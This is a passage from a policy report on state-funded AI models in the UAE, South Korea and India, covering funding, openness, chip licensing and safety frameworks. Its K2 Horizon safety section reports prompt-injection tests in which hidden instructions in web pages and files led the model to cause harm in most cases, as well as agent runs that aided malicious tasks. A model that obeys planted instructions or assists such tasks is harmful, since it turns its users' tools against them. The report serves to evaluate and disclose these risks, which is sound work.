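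The announcement's headline called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign". G42 and IFM made the announcement with Cerebras, a California chip company, so the phrase can only apply to the model and its data. V2 was still progress, because the first K2 Think was built on Alibaba's weights, which came without their training data, and IFM could not have told a customer what data had gone into it.

### K2 Horizon

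IFM released six K2 Horizon models on September 3, 2026. It trained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens and the flagship on about 15 trillion.

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | Intended hardware | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B | 23 billion | 15.1 trillion | Servers | 70.2% | 87.3% |
| 36B | 4 billion | 21.9 trillion | Workstations | 58.6% | 80.8% |
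| 32B | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | Workstations | 62.6% | 82.8% |
| 7B | 7 billion | 21.9 trillion | Laptops and phones | 44.6% | 75.6% |
| 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | Phones | 39.7% | 68.9% |
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | Watches and glasses | – | 27.3% |

*Terminal-Bench 2.1 is an older version of the coding-agent test used for Mistral Large 4. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. A dash means no reported score.*

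These figures come from the K2 Team's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which followed in November. Unlike Large 4, the models have a plain Apache 2.0 license, so any cloud company can host them without asking for permission.

IFM advertised more than it had ready. The launch announcement said that every model shipped with its training data, and Eric Xing, IFM's founder and MBZUAI's president, told Reuters the same (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). Cornelißen checked the links the next day and found that the two main datasets were not publicly accessible (*K2 Horizon*, 2026). The flagship model's page said the data, training code and intermediate versions would come later. MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* page listed the final version of the 32B model as still to come.

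By November IFM had caught up. The K2 team lists 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. The team does not redistribute its multilingual text or the datasets it took from others, but it names them, and it publishes the programs that generate the data for the later training stages. This is enough to make K2 Horizon a fully open model, although an outsider could not rebuild it exactly.

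*Jais 3* (2026) adapted the K2 Horizon models to Arabic and raised their average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points. Adding a language to a finished model can damage its other skills, so the developers mixed in K2's own training data to preserve them. They could do this because IFM had published the training data as well as the weights.

Although K2 Horizon is an Emirati model, it needed the extra Arabic training because multilingual text makes up only about 7% of its training mixture, and IFM collected more French than Arabic. IFM evidently aimed to compete internationally in coding and reasoning, and left Arabic to others.

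### How much of K2 is Emirati

IFM trained the K2 Horizon models itself, but foreign models generated much of the training data. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training corpus are synthetic. The K2 team used two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to solve math problems. GPT-OSS also wrote and solved programming tasks, rewrote the math solutions as textbook passages and dialogues, and composed texts from documents retrieved by a search system.

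The team did not check most of the math answers or run most of the code. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound reasoning, which strict filtering would discard. It put more effort into variety, because a model asked to write millions of programming problems tends to repeat the same few.

K2 Horizon is therefore independent of American and Chinese developers only in that no one can withdraw its public weights or the public models that helped write its training data. IFM's method still depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models. If OpenAI and Alibaba stopped, IFM would have to keep using older teacher models or pay for answers from closed models, whose terms often forbid using them to train competitors.

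### Close to the best open models

24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reports that the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor. Artificial Analysis had evidently made the index harder by October, when China's GLM-5.3 scored only 32 even though its predecessor, GLM-5.2, beats K2 Horizon on 14 of the 17 measures that the K2 team reports for both. K2 Horizon's score therefore does not put it far ahead of Mistral Large 4, which scored 26 at the end of that month.

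In the K2 team's own comparison, the flagship comes first or second among five open models on most tests of coding and of agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), but it is weaker at expert-level science. The comparison is selective, since it leaves out Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, two Chinese models that the team used as references in its safety tests. Among the mid-sized models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, well above K2's 32B model and also above the flagship.

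IFM did best with small models. K2's 7B version solved 72.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while Qwen3.5 9B solved 50.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, one of the best coding models in the world when it came out in May 2025, scored about the same as K2's 7B model. The test setups differ, and the small model surely knows much less, but within sixteen months a model that runs on a laptop could score about as well on this benchmark as a large data-center model.

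This weakens the case that small models are safe. They lag behind the frontier, but the lag may be a year or two for skills that developers can teach with synthetic data. Their use is also harder to monitor, because a compressed version of the 36B model runs at a comfortable speed on a desktop Mac. A criminal who wants to run the 375B flagship has to buy or rent a server, and a cloud company might notice.

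Training compute is a poor predictor of any of this. By the same rule of thumb, IFM used about 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train the flagship, less than TII used for the far weaker Falcon 180B three years earlier. The 32B model took more, about 4.6 × 10^24, because all of its parameters are active for every token. Both totals are below 10^25 operations, the level above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

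### What IFM's safety tests found

The K2 team tested the models as chatbots and as agents. In the chat tests, the flagship did very well on openly harmful requests, averaging 0.976 out of 1. It scored 0.918 against jailbreaks, down from 0.967 for its predecessor, K2-V2, but refused far fewer harmless requests. Among the direct-harm areas, it scored lowest on requests for help with cyberattacks, at 0.760.

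The agent tests went much worse. The team put the model in a sealed environment with a browser, files and a command line, and gave it 254 malicious tasks. The flagship gave at least partly usable help or carried out the harmful task in about 42% of them, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2 and 35% for Kimi K3. The team also hid hostile instructions in web pages and files that the model read while doing a harmless task. K2 Horizon fully refused in one of 40 cases, and 25 ended in harm. The team attributes this to what it calls shallow safety, in which the model recognizes alarming words but not alarming actions.

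The team concludes that "unattended or broad-authority agentic use is not supported by these results". According to Cornelißen, IFM had promoted the family in September as the first fully open model fleet for agents, and MBZUAI called the flagship "enterprise-ready". Companies that downloaded the flagship at launch had to wait about two months for the warning. Still, IFM deserves credit for publishing these figures, which are far more informative than the refusal rate Mistral gave for Large 4.

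The tests have two large gaps. The team assumed an attacker with only an ordinary chat window, so the scores apply only to unmodified models. An attacker may not even need to remove K2 Horizon's refusals, because anyone could start from a checkpoint saved before the final training and repeat the published recipe without the safety examples.

The other gap is that the team put help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of scope, along with deception, persuasion and other frontier risks. IFM has therefore not published whether the model could help a novice grow a pathogen. The team did write tests specific to the UAE, including malicious requests about government bodies, members of the royal family and critical infrastructure, and the flagship refused 99.5% of those requests.

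Full openness also has a safety benefit that open weights alone do not. The K2 corpus includes scientific papers from PubMed Central, and outsiders can search the data IFM has published for dangerous biology. They could then train a small model without that material and test whether it lacks the knowledge. If it does, developers could exclude the material from future training data, which should be harder for an attacker to undo than training a model to refuse. This would come too late for the weights already released.

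### Why the state does this, and which chips it needs

Officials justify the models mainly as a means to independence. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the president and head of the Advanced Technology Research Council, told WAM that having these capabilities at home gives the country real freedom to develop them and set its own priorities. Xing said the UAE had decided to build AI rather than wait for it. Najwa Aaraj, who runs TII, said sovereign AI has to understand language as people use it every day.

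These are reasons to build models, and only Xing gave reasons to publish them. He told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for a truly open release and show policymakers that an open model can also perform well. Reuters described the launch as part of the country's effort to become a global AI hub. That ambition seems the likelier motive for the government, because a country of about ten million people has a small home market, and a free model that foreign researchers use is good advertising.

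IFM still depends on American technology. It trained all six models on Nvidia H200 chips, copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's storage service, and used OpenAI's closed models to grade the safety tests. American exporters have needed a government license to ship advanced AI chips to the UAE since 2023, largely because Washington feared that China would get the chips or access to them. G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers before the Microsoft investment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements.

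Those conditions, as far as the department has made them public, protect the chips but do not restrict the models. Washington can delay the next K2 by refusing chip licenses, but it has let the Emirati institutes give away the models they train, including to Chinese companies that are barred from buying the same chips. The safeguards would therefore not stop the institutes from releasing a dangerous model unless the government changed their purpose.

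### G42's framework and the models outside it

G42 is the only one of the three with a published plan for severe risks. It issued its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, as it had promised in the Seoul commitments. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, helped with the framework. SaferAI's founder, Campos (2025), says in *The EU Code of Practice* that his organization co-wrote it.

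G42's online summary gives capability thresholds for two dangers, automated cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The company may add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation later. It promises to evaluate models throughout their life and to assign each one a deployment level and a security level, both from 1 to 4. Higher deployment levels require measures such as live monitoring and prompt filters. Higher security levels require access controls and, from level 3, encryption to prevent theft of the weights.

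G42's security scale contains the closest thing the UAE has to a rule against publishing a dangerous model. It mentions open-source release only at level 1, for models with no significant security risk. From level 2 it requires access controls, which cannot be enforced on weights that anyone can download, so a company that followed the scale would have to keep those models closed. The summary does not give the test results that would place a model at level 2.

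G42 also set up a board, led by its chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, to oversee the framework, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025). In a press release carried by PR Newswire, G42 promised internal audits, a yearly external review and a public transparency report. This is more than many developers offer, but G42 appoints the board itself, and no law requires it to act on the findings.

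The framework probably does not cover Falcon, because TII is a separate state institute and nothing in G42's summary extends to it. TII made the same promise in Seoul, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, as of December 2025, lists it among the signatories that had not published a framework. MBZUAI appears neither in that group nor among those that had published one.

Whether G42's framework covers K2 is less clear. G42 took part in announcing K2 Think V2, and Compass, apparently the platform of G42's subsidiary Core42, was one of the services that offered K2 Horizon at launch. According to The National, the safeguards apply to products that G42 will deploy externally, which could include a hosted K2. But the summary names no models, and IFM does not invoke the framework in its safety chapter. IFM also left out the biological evaluation that G42 requires. Either the framework does not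 apply to K2 Horizon, or somebody carried out that evaluation and did not publish it.

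## South Korea: the national foundation model contest

South Korea is choosing its national champions through an elimination contest, which the Ministry of Science and ICT launched in June 2025. The state lends developers chips and data to build large general-purpose models, and evaluators drop the weakest teams each round. Three of the original five teams remain in December 2026, and the ministry plans to pick the final two in February 2027. The ministry has also concluded that the contest is too small to keep up with the leaders, and has started two more programs, one for a far more capable model and one for a model specialized in cybersecurity.

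### What the state lends and what it asks for

Most of the support is computing. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the ministry provided around 768 Nvidia B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and raised this to about 1,000 for the second half. Each remaining team gets about 1,000, according to Lee Seong-yeob (2026), in *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*. Lee Seong-yeob, who teaches technology law at Korea University, lists the rest of the package: 10 billion won (about $7 million) to jointly buy copyrighted works, 3 to 5 billion won a year to build and process data, and 2 billion won a year to recruit researchers from abroad.

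A thousand B200 GPUs running at 40% of their rated speed for the five months of the current round could perform about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A team would have to spend nearly the whole round on one training run to reach that threshold, but the contest's support is no longer trivial.

In return, the ministry wants a model with at least 95% of the performance of the best global models released in the previous six months. Because the leading models also improve, a team can make a great deal of progress without getting closer to this target. The difficulty of reaching 95% also depends on the test. Where the leader scores 98%, a rival needs about 93%, which many weaker models can reach. On the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%, a rival would need nearly 44%, more than twice Mistral Large 4's score. In October 2026, Ryu Je-myung, the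 vice minister who runs the contest, told reporters that he wanted a concrete goal for the next program in place of the "vague" 95% standard (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*).

The teams seem to have promised in their bids to publish their weights, rather than being required to as a fixed condition of support. When the ministry named the first five teams in August 2025, it said they all planned open releases that allowed commercial use. All five put weights on Hugging Face for the first round. SK Telecom used the permissive Apache 2.0 license. Upstage adapted that license to require credit for its Solar models, and LG AI Research and Naver Cloud wrote their own licenses.

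Lee Seong-yeob names independence and global competitiveness, but not openness, as the contest's core requirements. An open model can still earn its developer points, because the evaluators consider how much a model helps the wider Korean industry, and other companies can build on weights they can download. But a team that wanted to keep a stronger model closed would probably have to persuade only the ministry.

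### The dispute over training from scratch

The contest's worst dispute was over whether the teams' models were independent of foreign ones. The government wanted Korean teams to train their models from scratch, starting with random weights, rather than adapt foreign models. In early January 2026, shortly before the first elimination, critics accused three of the five teams of not meeting this standard.

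The most serious accusation, against Upstage, was also the weakest. Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the Korean startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived Solar Open from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Z.ai. He had found that the two models' normalization weights, the tiny share of a model's weights that rescale signals between layers, were very similar. He used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. But normalization weights usually start at one and stay positive, so even those of unrelated models point in nearly the same direction. Upstage showed its training records and early checkpoints at a public session, and Ko apologized.

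Critics pointed out that the code for running SK Telecom's A.X K1 model resembled DeepSeek's. The company answered that this code is separate from the weights, and that it had trained the weights itself. Developers routinely borrow published code and designs, which saves them little of the cost of training.

The complaint about Naver Cloud was correct. Its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Naver acknowledged this, comparing the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model, which it had trained itself, to the brain.

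On January 15, 2026, the ministry ruled that teams could use open-source designs and code but had to start from blank weights and do the training themselves. It disqualified Naver for using Alibaba's encoder weights, which Naver had not trained further, although Naver's score would have put it among the four teams that advanced. NC AI, an affiliate of a video game company, had the lowest score and was eliminated. LG AI Research came first in all three parts of the evaluation.

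The ministry had planned to drop one team but had lost two, so it reopened the contest for one place. Naver declined to apply again. Motif Technologies, a startup, joined in February.

The ruling is clear, but it covers only weights. A team could comply by training a model from scratch on trillions of words generated by a foreign model, much as IFM in Abu Dhabi trained K2 Horizon. The rule also does little to make access more secure, since Naver already had its own copy of the encoder. Requiring teams to train from scratch makes more sense as industrial policy, because engineers who have done it can do it again, and that experience is hard to get by adapting someone else's model.

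### August 2026: Motif's elimination

The ministry announced on August 18 that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced from the second round, which four teams had entered. According to Lee Gyu-lee, the four teams averaged 22.5 out of 40 points on benchmarks, 28.8 out of 35 on expert assessments and 17.6 out of 25 on user evaluations.

| Team | First-round model | Parameters (active) | Second-round model | Outcome by December 2026 |
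|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE | 236 billion (23 billion) | K-EXAONE 2.0 | In the third round |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 | 519 billion (33 billion) | A.X K2 | In the third round |
| Upstage | Solar Open | 102 billion (12 billion) | Solar Open2 | In the third round |
| Motif Technologies | – | – | Motif 3 | Joined in February, cut in August |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | 32 billion (all) | – | Disqualified in January |
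| NC AI | VAETKI | 112 billion (10 billion) | – | Cut in January |

*A dash means that the team did not take part in that round. The parameter counts are for the first-round models.*

Motif, which was eliminated, had the best-known result of the four entrants. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ranking tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. IFM's K2 Horizon matched that score a few weeks later. All four contest entries scored above 31.

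Ryu praised Motif's technology but said it had scored somewhat lower on usability and applicability. The published gaps between the best and worst teams were 4 points on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert assessments and 5 on user evaluations. A team could therefore lead on benchmarks by up to 4 points and still lose overall, because it could fall up to 7.4 points behind on the other two parts. The ministry did not publish rankings, so it is unclear whether Motif led on the ministry's benchmarks.

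The ministry mostly cited customers and partners as its reasons for advancing the others. It credited SK Telecom with large commercial deployments as well as strong results in math and Korean. Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum and was working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. A startup with a good model but few users was bound to struggle on these criteria. They are reasonable if the aim is to get Korean AI into use, but they fit poorly with a target defined by performance.

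They also fit poorly with the plan the ministry had announced a month earlier, in July. *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (Jung Jong-oh, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to obtain a model in the global top ten by the end of the year. Motif 3 was the only Korean model that had reached the top ten. Motif filed an objection, which the ministry rejected in September, saying it would explain its reasons later.

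### Safety in the scoring

None of the evaluation's three parts is a safety test. Safety counted to some extent, because the ministry said LG's model had rated highly for reliability and risk management, presumably with the experts. But a team could offset a poor safety rating with a better chatbot. South Korea has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024, but Lee Gyu-lee's account of the scoring mentions no role for it.

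A model could therefore advance and earn its team more chips without anyone having checked whether it could help with a serious cyberattack or a biological weapon. As with Mistral Large 4, the lack of a check was probably harmless while stronger Chinese models were available. The ministry could still add one for the third round, because in October it was discussing that round's criteria with the teams. A dangerous-capability test that every team had to pass would cost little compared with the chips, and the evaluators could run it before a team published its weights.

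### Why the ministry changed course

Ryu traces the change to April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of the model that the US government later restricted. The ministry consulted companies and experts until mid-June. He said in Lee Na-yeon's interview (2026), *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* that they agreed competition had moved to a different level and the contest was too small to respond. The talks were ending just as Washington suspended foreign access to Mythos 5, which strengthened the case for spending more.

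Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said in July that a model comparable to Mythos would take about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, at a hardware cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won, while Korean developers were receiving the equivalent of 500 to 735 chips. He also expected governments to tighten their control over the strongest models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He said the United States had already turned from open models toward closed ones and that China might eventually do the same.

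By October the ministry had planned a separate frontier program with a budget of 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the state's money, which would bring the total to around $7 billion. Even one company using 10,000 older B200 chips could exceed 10^26 operations in five months.

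The contest lends chips to several rivals, whereas the frontier program would buy shares, possibly in a new company combining the country's best developers. Ryu wants the public to share in any returns. Companies had told the ministry that giving each rival a few more chips would not close the gap, and that it should concentrate its resources instead.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2, 2026. It includes the 9.4 trillion won for AI that the ministry had requested. Of this, 4.6 trillion won is for chips, data and talent for a top-tier Korean model, according to Kim Dong-won (2026), *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The money was to come from a new Future Response Fund. Parliament created the fund but cut its planned spending by 6.4 trillion won, according to Park Yun-ho (2026), *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*. The ministry planned to invite applications as soon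 as the budget passed, choose where to invest as early as February, and begin work in March 2027.

Ryu thinks matching the richest American companies is unrealistic, but he believes this much money could produce a model close to China's best open ones. South Korea would then have spent about $7 billion, half of it public, on a model similar to those it can already download for free. The best argument for spending the money anyway is Bae's warning about China, because if China stops publishing its models, only countries that can train their own will get newer ones.

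### The case for and against running both programs

The ministry insists that the contest will continue. It will choose the two finalists in February and support them through 2027, when they may join the frontier program or adapt their models for particular industries. Bae argued in a Facebook post that "not all AI needed in industries has to be a massive frontier model" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Companies also have to consider cost, speed and security. He told parliament that the frontier program is for cybersecurity threats and problems that nobody has yet solved.

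Critics doubt that the two will stay distinct. Lee Seong-yeob said companies and public bodies would simply use the frontier model once it existed, according to Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. In August, he had argued for turning the contest into a single continuous project that leads to a frontier model. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said the contest had originally set out to build a frontier model. He wants the government to define the contest's new goal and avoid paying twice for the same data.

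Bae is partly right, since a hospital that needs to summarize records does not need the most powerful model available. But smaller models for industry do not require a separate national contest. The frontier developer could train them on the outputs of its large model, as many companies already do.

The order of events has also annoyed participants. Applications for the frontier program were due to open in December, two months before the contest ends. One of the contest's expert evaluators told Lee Na-yeon that this was bound to confuse the companies. The ministry has not decided whether to give the finalists any advantage, and Ryu says consideration for them must not distort how it allocates the money. After competing for more than a year, the winners may gain only the chance to apply for the frontier program alongside the companies they beat.

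Lawmakers have asked how the ministry decided on the program, one of the largest public investments in a single AI model anywhere. At a parliamentary audit on October 6, Park Jeong-ha of the opposition People Power Party demanded records of the meetings. Bae replied that he had proposed the program himself and discussed it with the president's office and the budget authorities. He said the idea was still at an early stage and some minutes were not in order, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

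Korean model developers also need customers. The government is creating some demand through "AI for all", a set of free public chatbots and agents due on December 15, 2026, from teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao. According to Lee Seong-yeob, these services must use qualifying Korean models for at least half of their AI use, and a company with its own model must use other Korean companies' models for at least 30%. This gives developers a reason to let competitors use their models, but they could do so through an API without publishing the weights.

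### The cybersecurity model

Bae announced a plan for a Korean cybersecurity model on July 16, 2026, about two weeks after Washington lifted its restrictions on Mythos. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) describes the plan as a response to the risk of relying on foreign technology for national defense. Bae wanted to train existing Korean models further on security data and have the public sector using the result by the end of the year.

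The ministry offered one consortium 256 B200 chips for ten months, and rivals in the contest teamed up to bid for them. SK Telecom brought in Upstage on the last day for applications. Naver Cloud and the LG companies merged their bids the same day, according to Choi Hyo-kyung's *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* (2026). Naver's group won on September 3, less than eight months after the ministry disqualified Naver for using Chinese weights.

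Naver has since made the project much bigger. Its executives told Jang Yu-mi (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, that the company would commit 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, and train a model of around 300 billion parameters from scratch. The model is due in February 2027, for the government's midterm review, so Bae's year-end date has evidently slipped.

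The consortium is building two models that train against each other. LG's, based on EXAONE, looks for vulnerabilities and plans attacks. Naver's, based on HyperCLOVA X, tries to detect and block the attacks. Each improvement in one model gives the other a harder problem to learn from. The consortium has also collected about 830 terabytes of security data and plans to train the models on records of how experts solved real cases, including their failed attempts. Naver's Sung Nak-ho said a model needs such demonstrations before it can learn complex problems by trial and error. Afterward, the companies intend to turn the two into models that can both attack and defend.

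LG aims for at least 80% of GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym, which tests how well models work with real vulnerabilities. This target may not be hard to reach, because GLM-5.3 did poorly on the related CyberGym-E2E test.

Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, thinks the government has confused two goals. He told Park Jin-hyung (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건* that it should not restrict developers to particular Korean models if it wants a world-class security model. Lee Yong-jun of Far East University told ZDNet Korea that the project had started late and that American companies were widening their lead. But he saw an advantage in adapting a model to the state-backed hackers who target South Korea, particularly North Korean ones.

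Kim is right about performance, because a team free to start from the best open model would save months. But many public bodies are reluctant to send sensitive security data abroad, and Korean security firms cannot get the early access to frontier models that their foreign competitors have. Running a foreign open model on a Korean server would solve both problems, at least until the model became outdated.

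### Whether the stronger models will be open

The ministry had not decided how to structure the frontier program when it presented the plan in October, and through early December it had not publicly committed to publishing the weights of either new model. Officials' descriptions suggest that both models will be less open than those in the contest.

Ryu calls the frontier model a national security and strategic asset in Ahn Se-jun (2026), *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, and governments do not usually let foreign rivals copy such assets. The funding also favors keeping the weights closed, since private investors will have put in billions of dollars and the state wants returns on its shares. But Ryu measures success against Chinese open models, and few foreigners would pay for a closed Korean model that was no better than a free Chinese one.

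Owning shares would also give the government a power it lacks over the contest's teams. As a large investor, it could insist on terms that give it a say in any release. It has good reason to do so before the company exists, when it can still refuse to invest.

The ministry says it wants Korean companies and institutions to be able to build security services on the cybersecurity model (Choi Hyo-kyung, 2026, *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?*). The consortium can make that possible by giving them the weights under contract, without publishing the weights on Hugging Face. Lee Seong-yeob has already urged the government to work out which parts of the model need to be closed. LG's half is the obvious candidate, because the consortium is training it to find ways into other people's systems, and a buyer who only wants to defend a network could manage with Naver's half.

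This project at least has safety checks planned. Universities and the Financial Security Institute, which protects Korean banks from hackers, will evaluate the models' performance and safety. Naver also wants the state's National Security Research Institute to examine them. The results would be most useful before anyone decides whether to release the weights. The state's ten months of support end in the summer of 2027, and the companies plan to combine the attacking and defending abilities after that. The version most dangerous to publish may therefore arrive when the ministry can no longer pressure the companies by withholding chips.

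## India: subsidized models under the IndiaAI Mission

India subsidizes computing for its model builders, as South Korea does, but it spreads the chips over many more projects and takes shares in some of the companies. The IndiaAI Mission does not require developers to publish their weights. Sarvam AI, the best-known developer in the program, published its weights anyway, after a public argument about what taxpayers should get for their money. Sarvam's models do very well in Indian languages on the company's own test, but they trail other open models of similar size in independent tests.

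### The money and the chips

The Indian cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024, with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) for seven programs, including datasets, training courses and startup funding. South Korea plans to spend almost three times as much on its frontier model alone.

Private cloud companies supply the chips. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) asked them to bid a price for each type of chip, and let other companies join the pool if they matched the lowest bid. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the winning bid for an Nvidia H100 rented for six months was 139 rupees (about $1.60) an hour, compared with a market price of about 400. The Mission also pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, which can bring the price down to about 83 rupees. By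 February 2026 the pool had grown to 38,000 GPUs, according to *India AI Stack* (2026) from PIB, the government's press office. Some of the original bids were for much weaker chips than the H100, so this total probably overstates the pool's capacity for training large models.

Model builders get special terms, but accounts of them conflict. PIB says the Mission supports up to 25% of startups' computing costs through grants and equity, while Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* puts the figure at 100%. Sarvam's numbers fit the higher figure. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) values the government's support for the company at 2.47 billion rupees (about $28 million). Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100s for six months, which would cost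 almost exactly that much at 139 rupees per GPU-hour. It also reports a subsidy of 987 million rupees, or 40% of the total. The Mission therefore probably covered Sarvam's whole bill, 40% as the ordinary subsidy and the rest in exchange for a future stake.

MeitY invited proposals on January 30, 2025, and had received 506 by the end of April, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*. An expert panel judged the teams and their technical plans, timetables, intended uses and finances. Winners receive support in stages as they meet milestones. Sarvam was selected first, on April 26, and Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI soon followed. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the Mission had accepted 20 proposals by July 2026, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. Five had led to public models, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models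 Under IndiaAI Mission*.

### What the state gets in return

Under the terms of the call, as reprinted by the newspaper Janmabhumi, the developer keeps the intellectual property and the government gets a perpetual license to use the model for public purposes. The Mission may later buy equity on mutually agreed terms. The call does not require developers to publish weights. Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of the Mission, told applicants that the chosen model "will be monetised" and that the government would stay free to use it for the public good (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*).

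The license gives the government much of what it would gain from open weights, but Indian companies, universities and hospitals would still depend on the developer's service.

The government's equity stakes are small. Sarvam gave it convertible debentures, which are loans that turn into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre may take 1-2% stake in AI startup Sarvam under IndiaAI Mission* reports that these should become 1–2% of the company at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since the unsubsidized 60% of Sarvam's bill, about $17 million, would buy 1.1% at that valuation. A shareholder that small cannot normally stop a company from releasing a model.

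Sarvam promised in July 2025 to release its models under permissive licenses, but only after coming under pressure. Paras Chopra, who founded the software company Wingify, had asked why privately funded startups were publishing their work while Sarvam's subsidized work stayed closed. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, replied that the state was getting equity in exchange for the computing it provided. That was a fair answer for 60% of the money, but the other 40% looks like a plain subsidy.

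Officials encourage developers to release their models openly, but the Mission's call for proposals left the decision to them, and the rules still did not require it in February 2026. That month the Mission co-published a policy brief, *Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which urges the government to set minimum levels of openness for publicly funded AI, such as releasing the code, weights and evaluation data. It also suggests giving open projects priority access to chips. Neither recommendation would make much sense if the Mission already required open release.

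### The dispute over Sarvam-M

Sarvam had already published smaller models, and the release of one of them, Sarvam-M, had gone badly. Sarvam released the 24-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face on May 23, 2025, under the Apache 2.0 license, less than a month after the Mission chose the company to build a national model. Sarvam had made it by further training Mistral Small, a French open-weight model, with a focus on Indian languages and reasoning.

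Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, wrote on X that the model had 23 downloads two days after its release, and called this embarrassing. Two days is too short to judge a model. He also complained that India's leading AI startup had launched an adapted Mistral model as its flagship. This complaint was more serious, because the government had just picked the company to reduce India's dependence on foreign models.

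Sarvam had not broken any rules, though. Singh had told applicants that they could build on existing open models if they convinced the experts. Many sovereign models elsewhere are also adapted from existing models. South Korea later disqualified Naver for using a foreign component in a model Naver had otherwise trained itself. Sarvam-M was also not the model the Mission had selected Sarvam to build.

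Adapting Mistral Small was quick and cheap. The main cost to India's independence was that Sarvam could not check Mistral's training data.

### The models Sarvam trained from scratch

Sarvam announced two much more ambitious models on February 18, 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit, and said it would release both as open source (Padmanabhan (2026), *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models*). It released them on March 6, the date API Evangelist's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* (2026) gives for the company's release post. The weights are on Hugging Face and on AIKosh, the Mission's own repository, under Apache 2.0. Sarvam did not release the training data, so the models are open-weight but not fully open.

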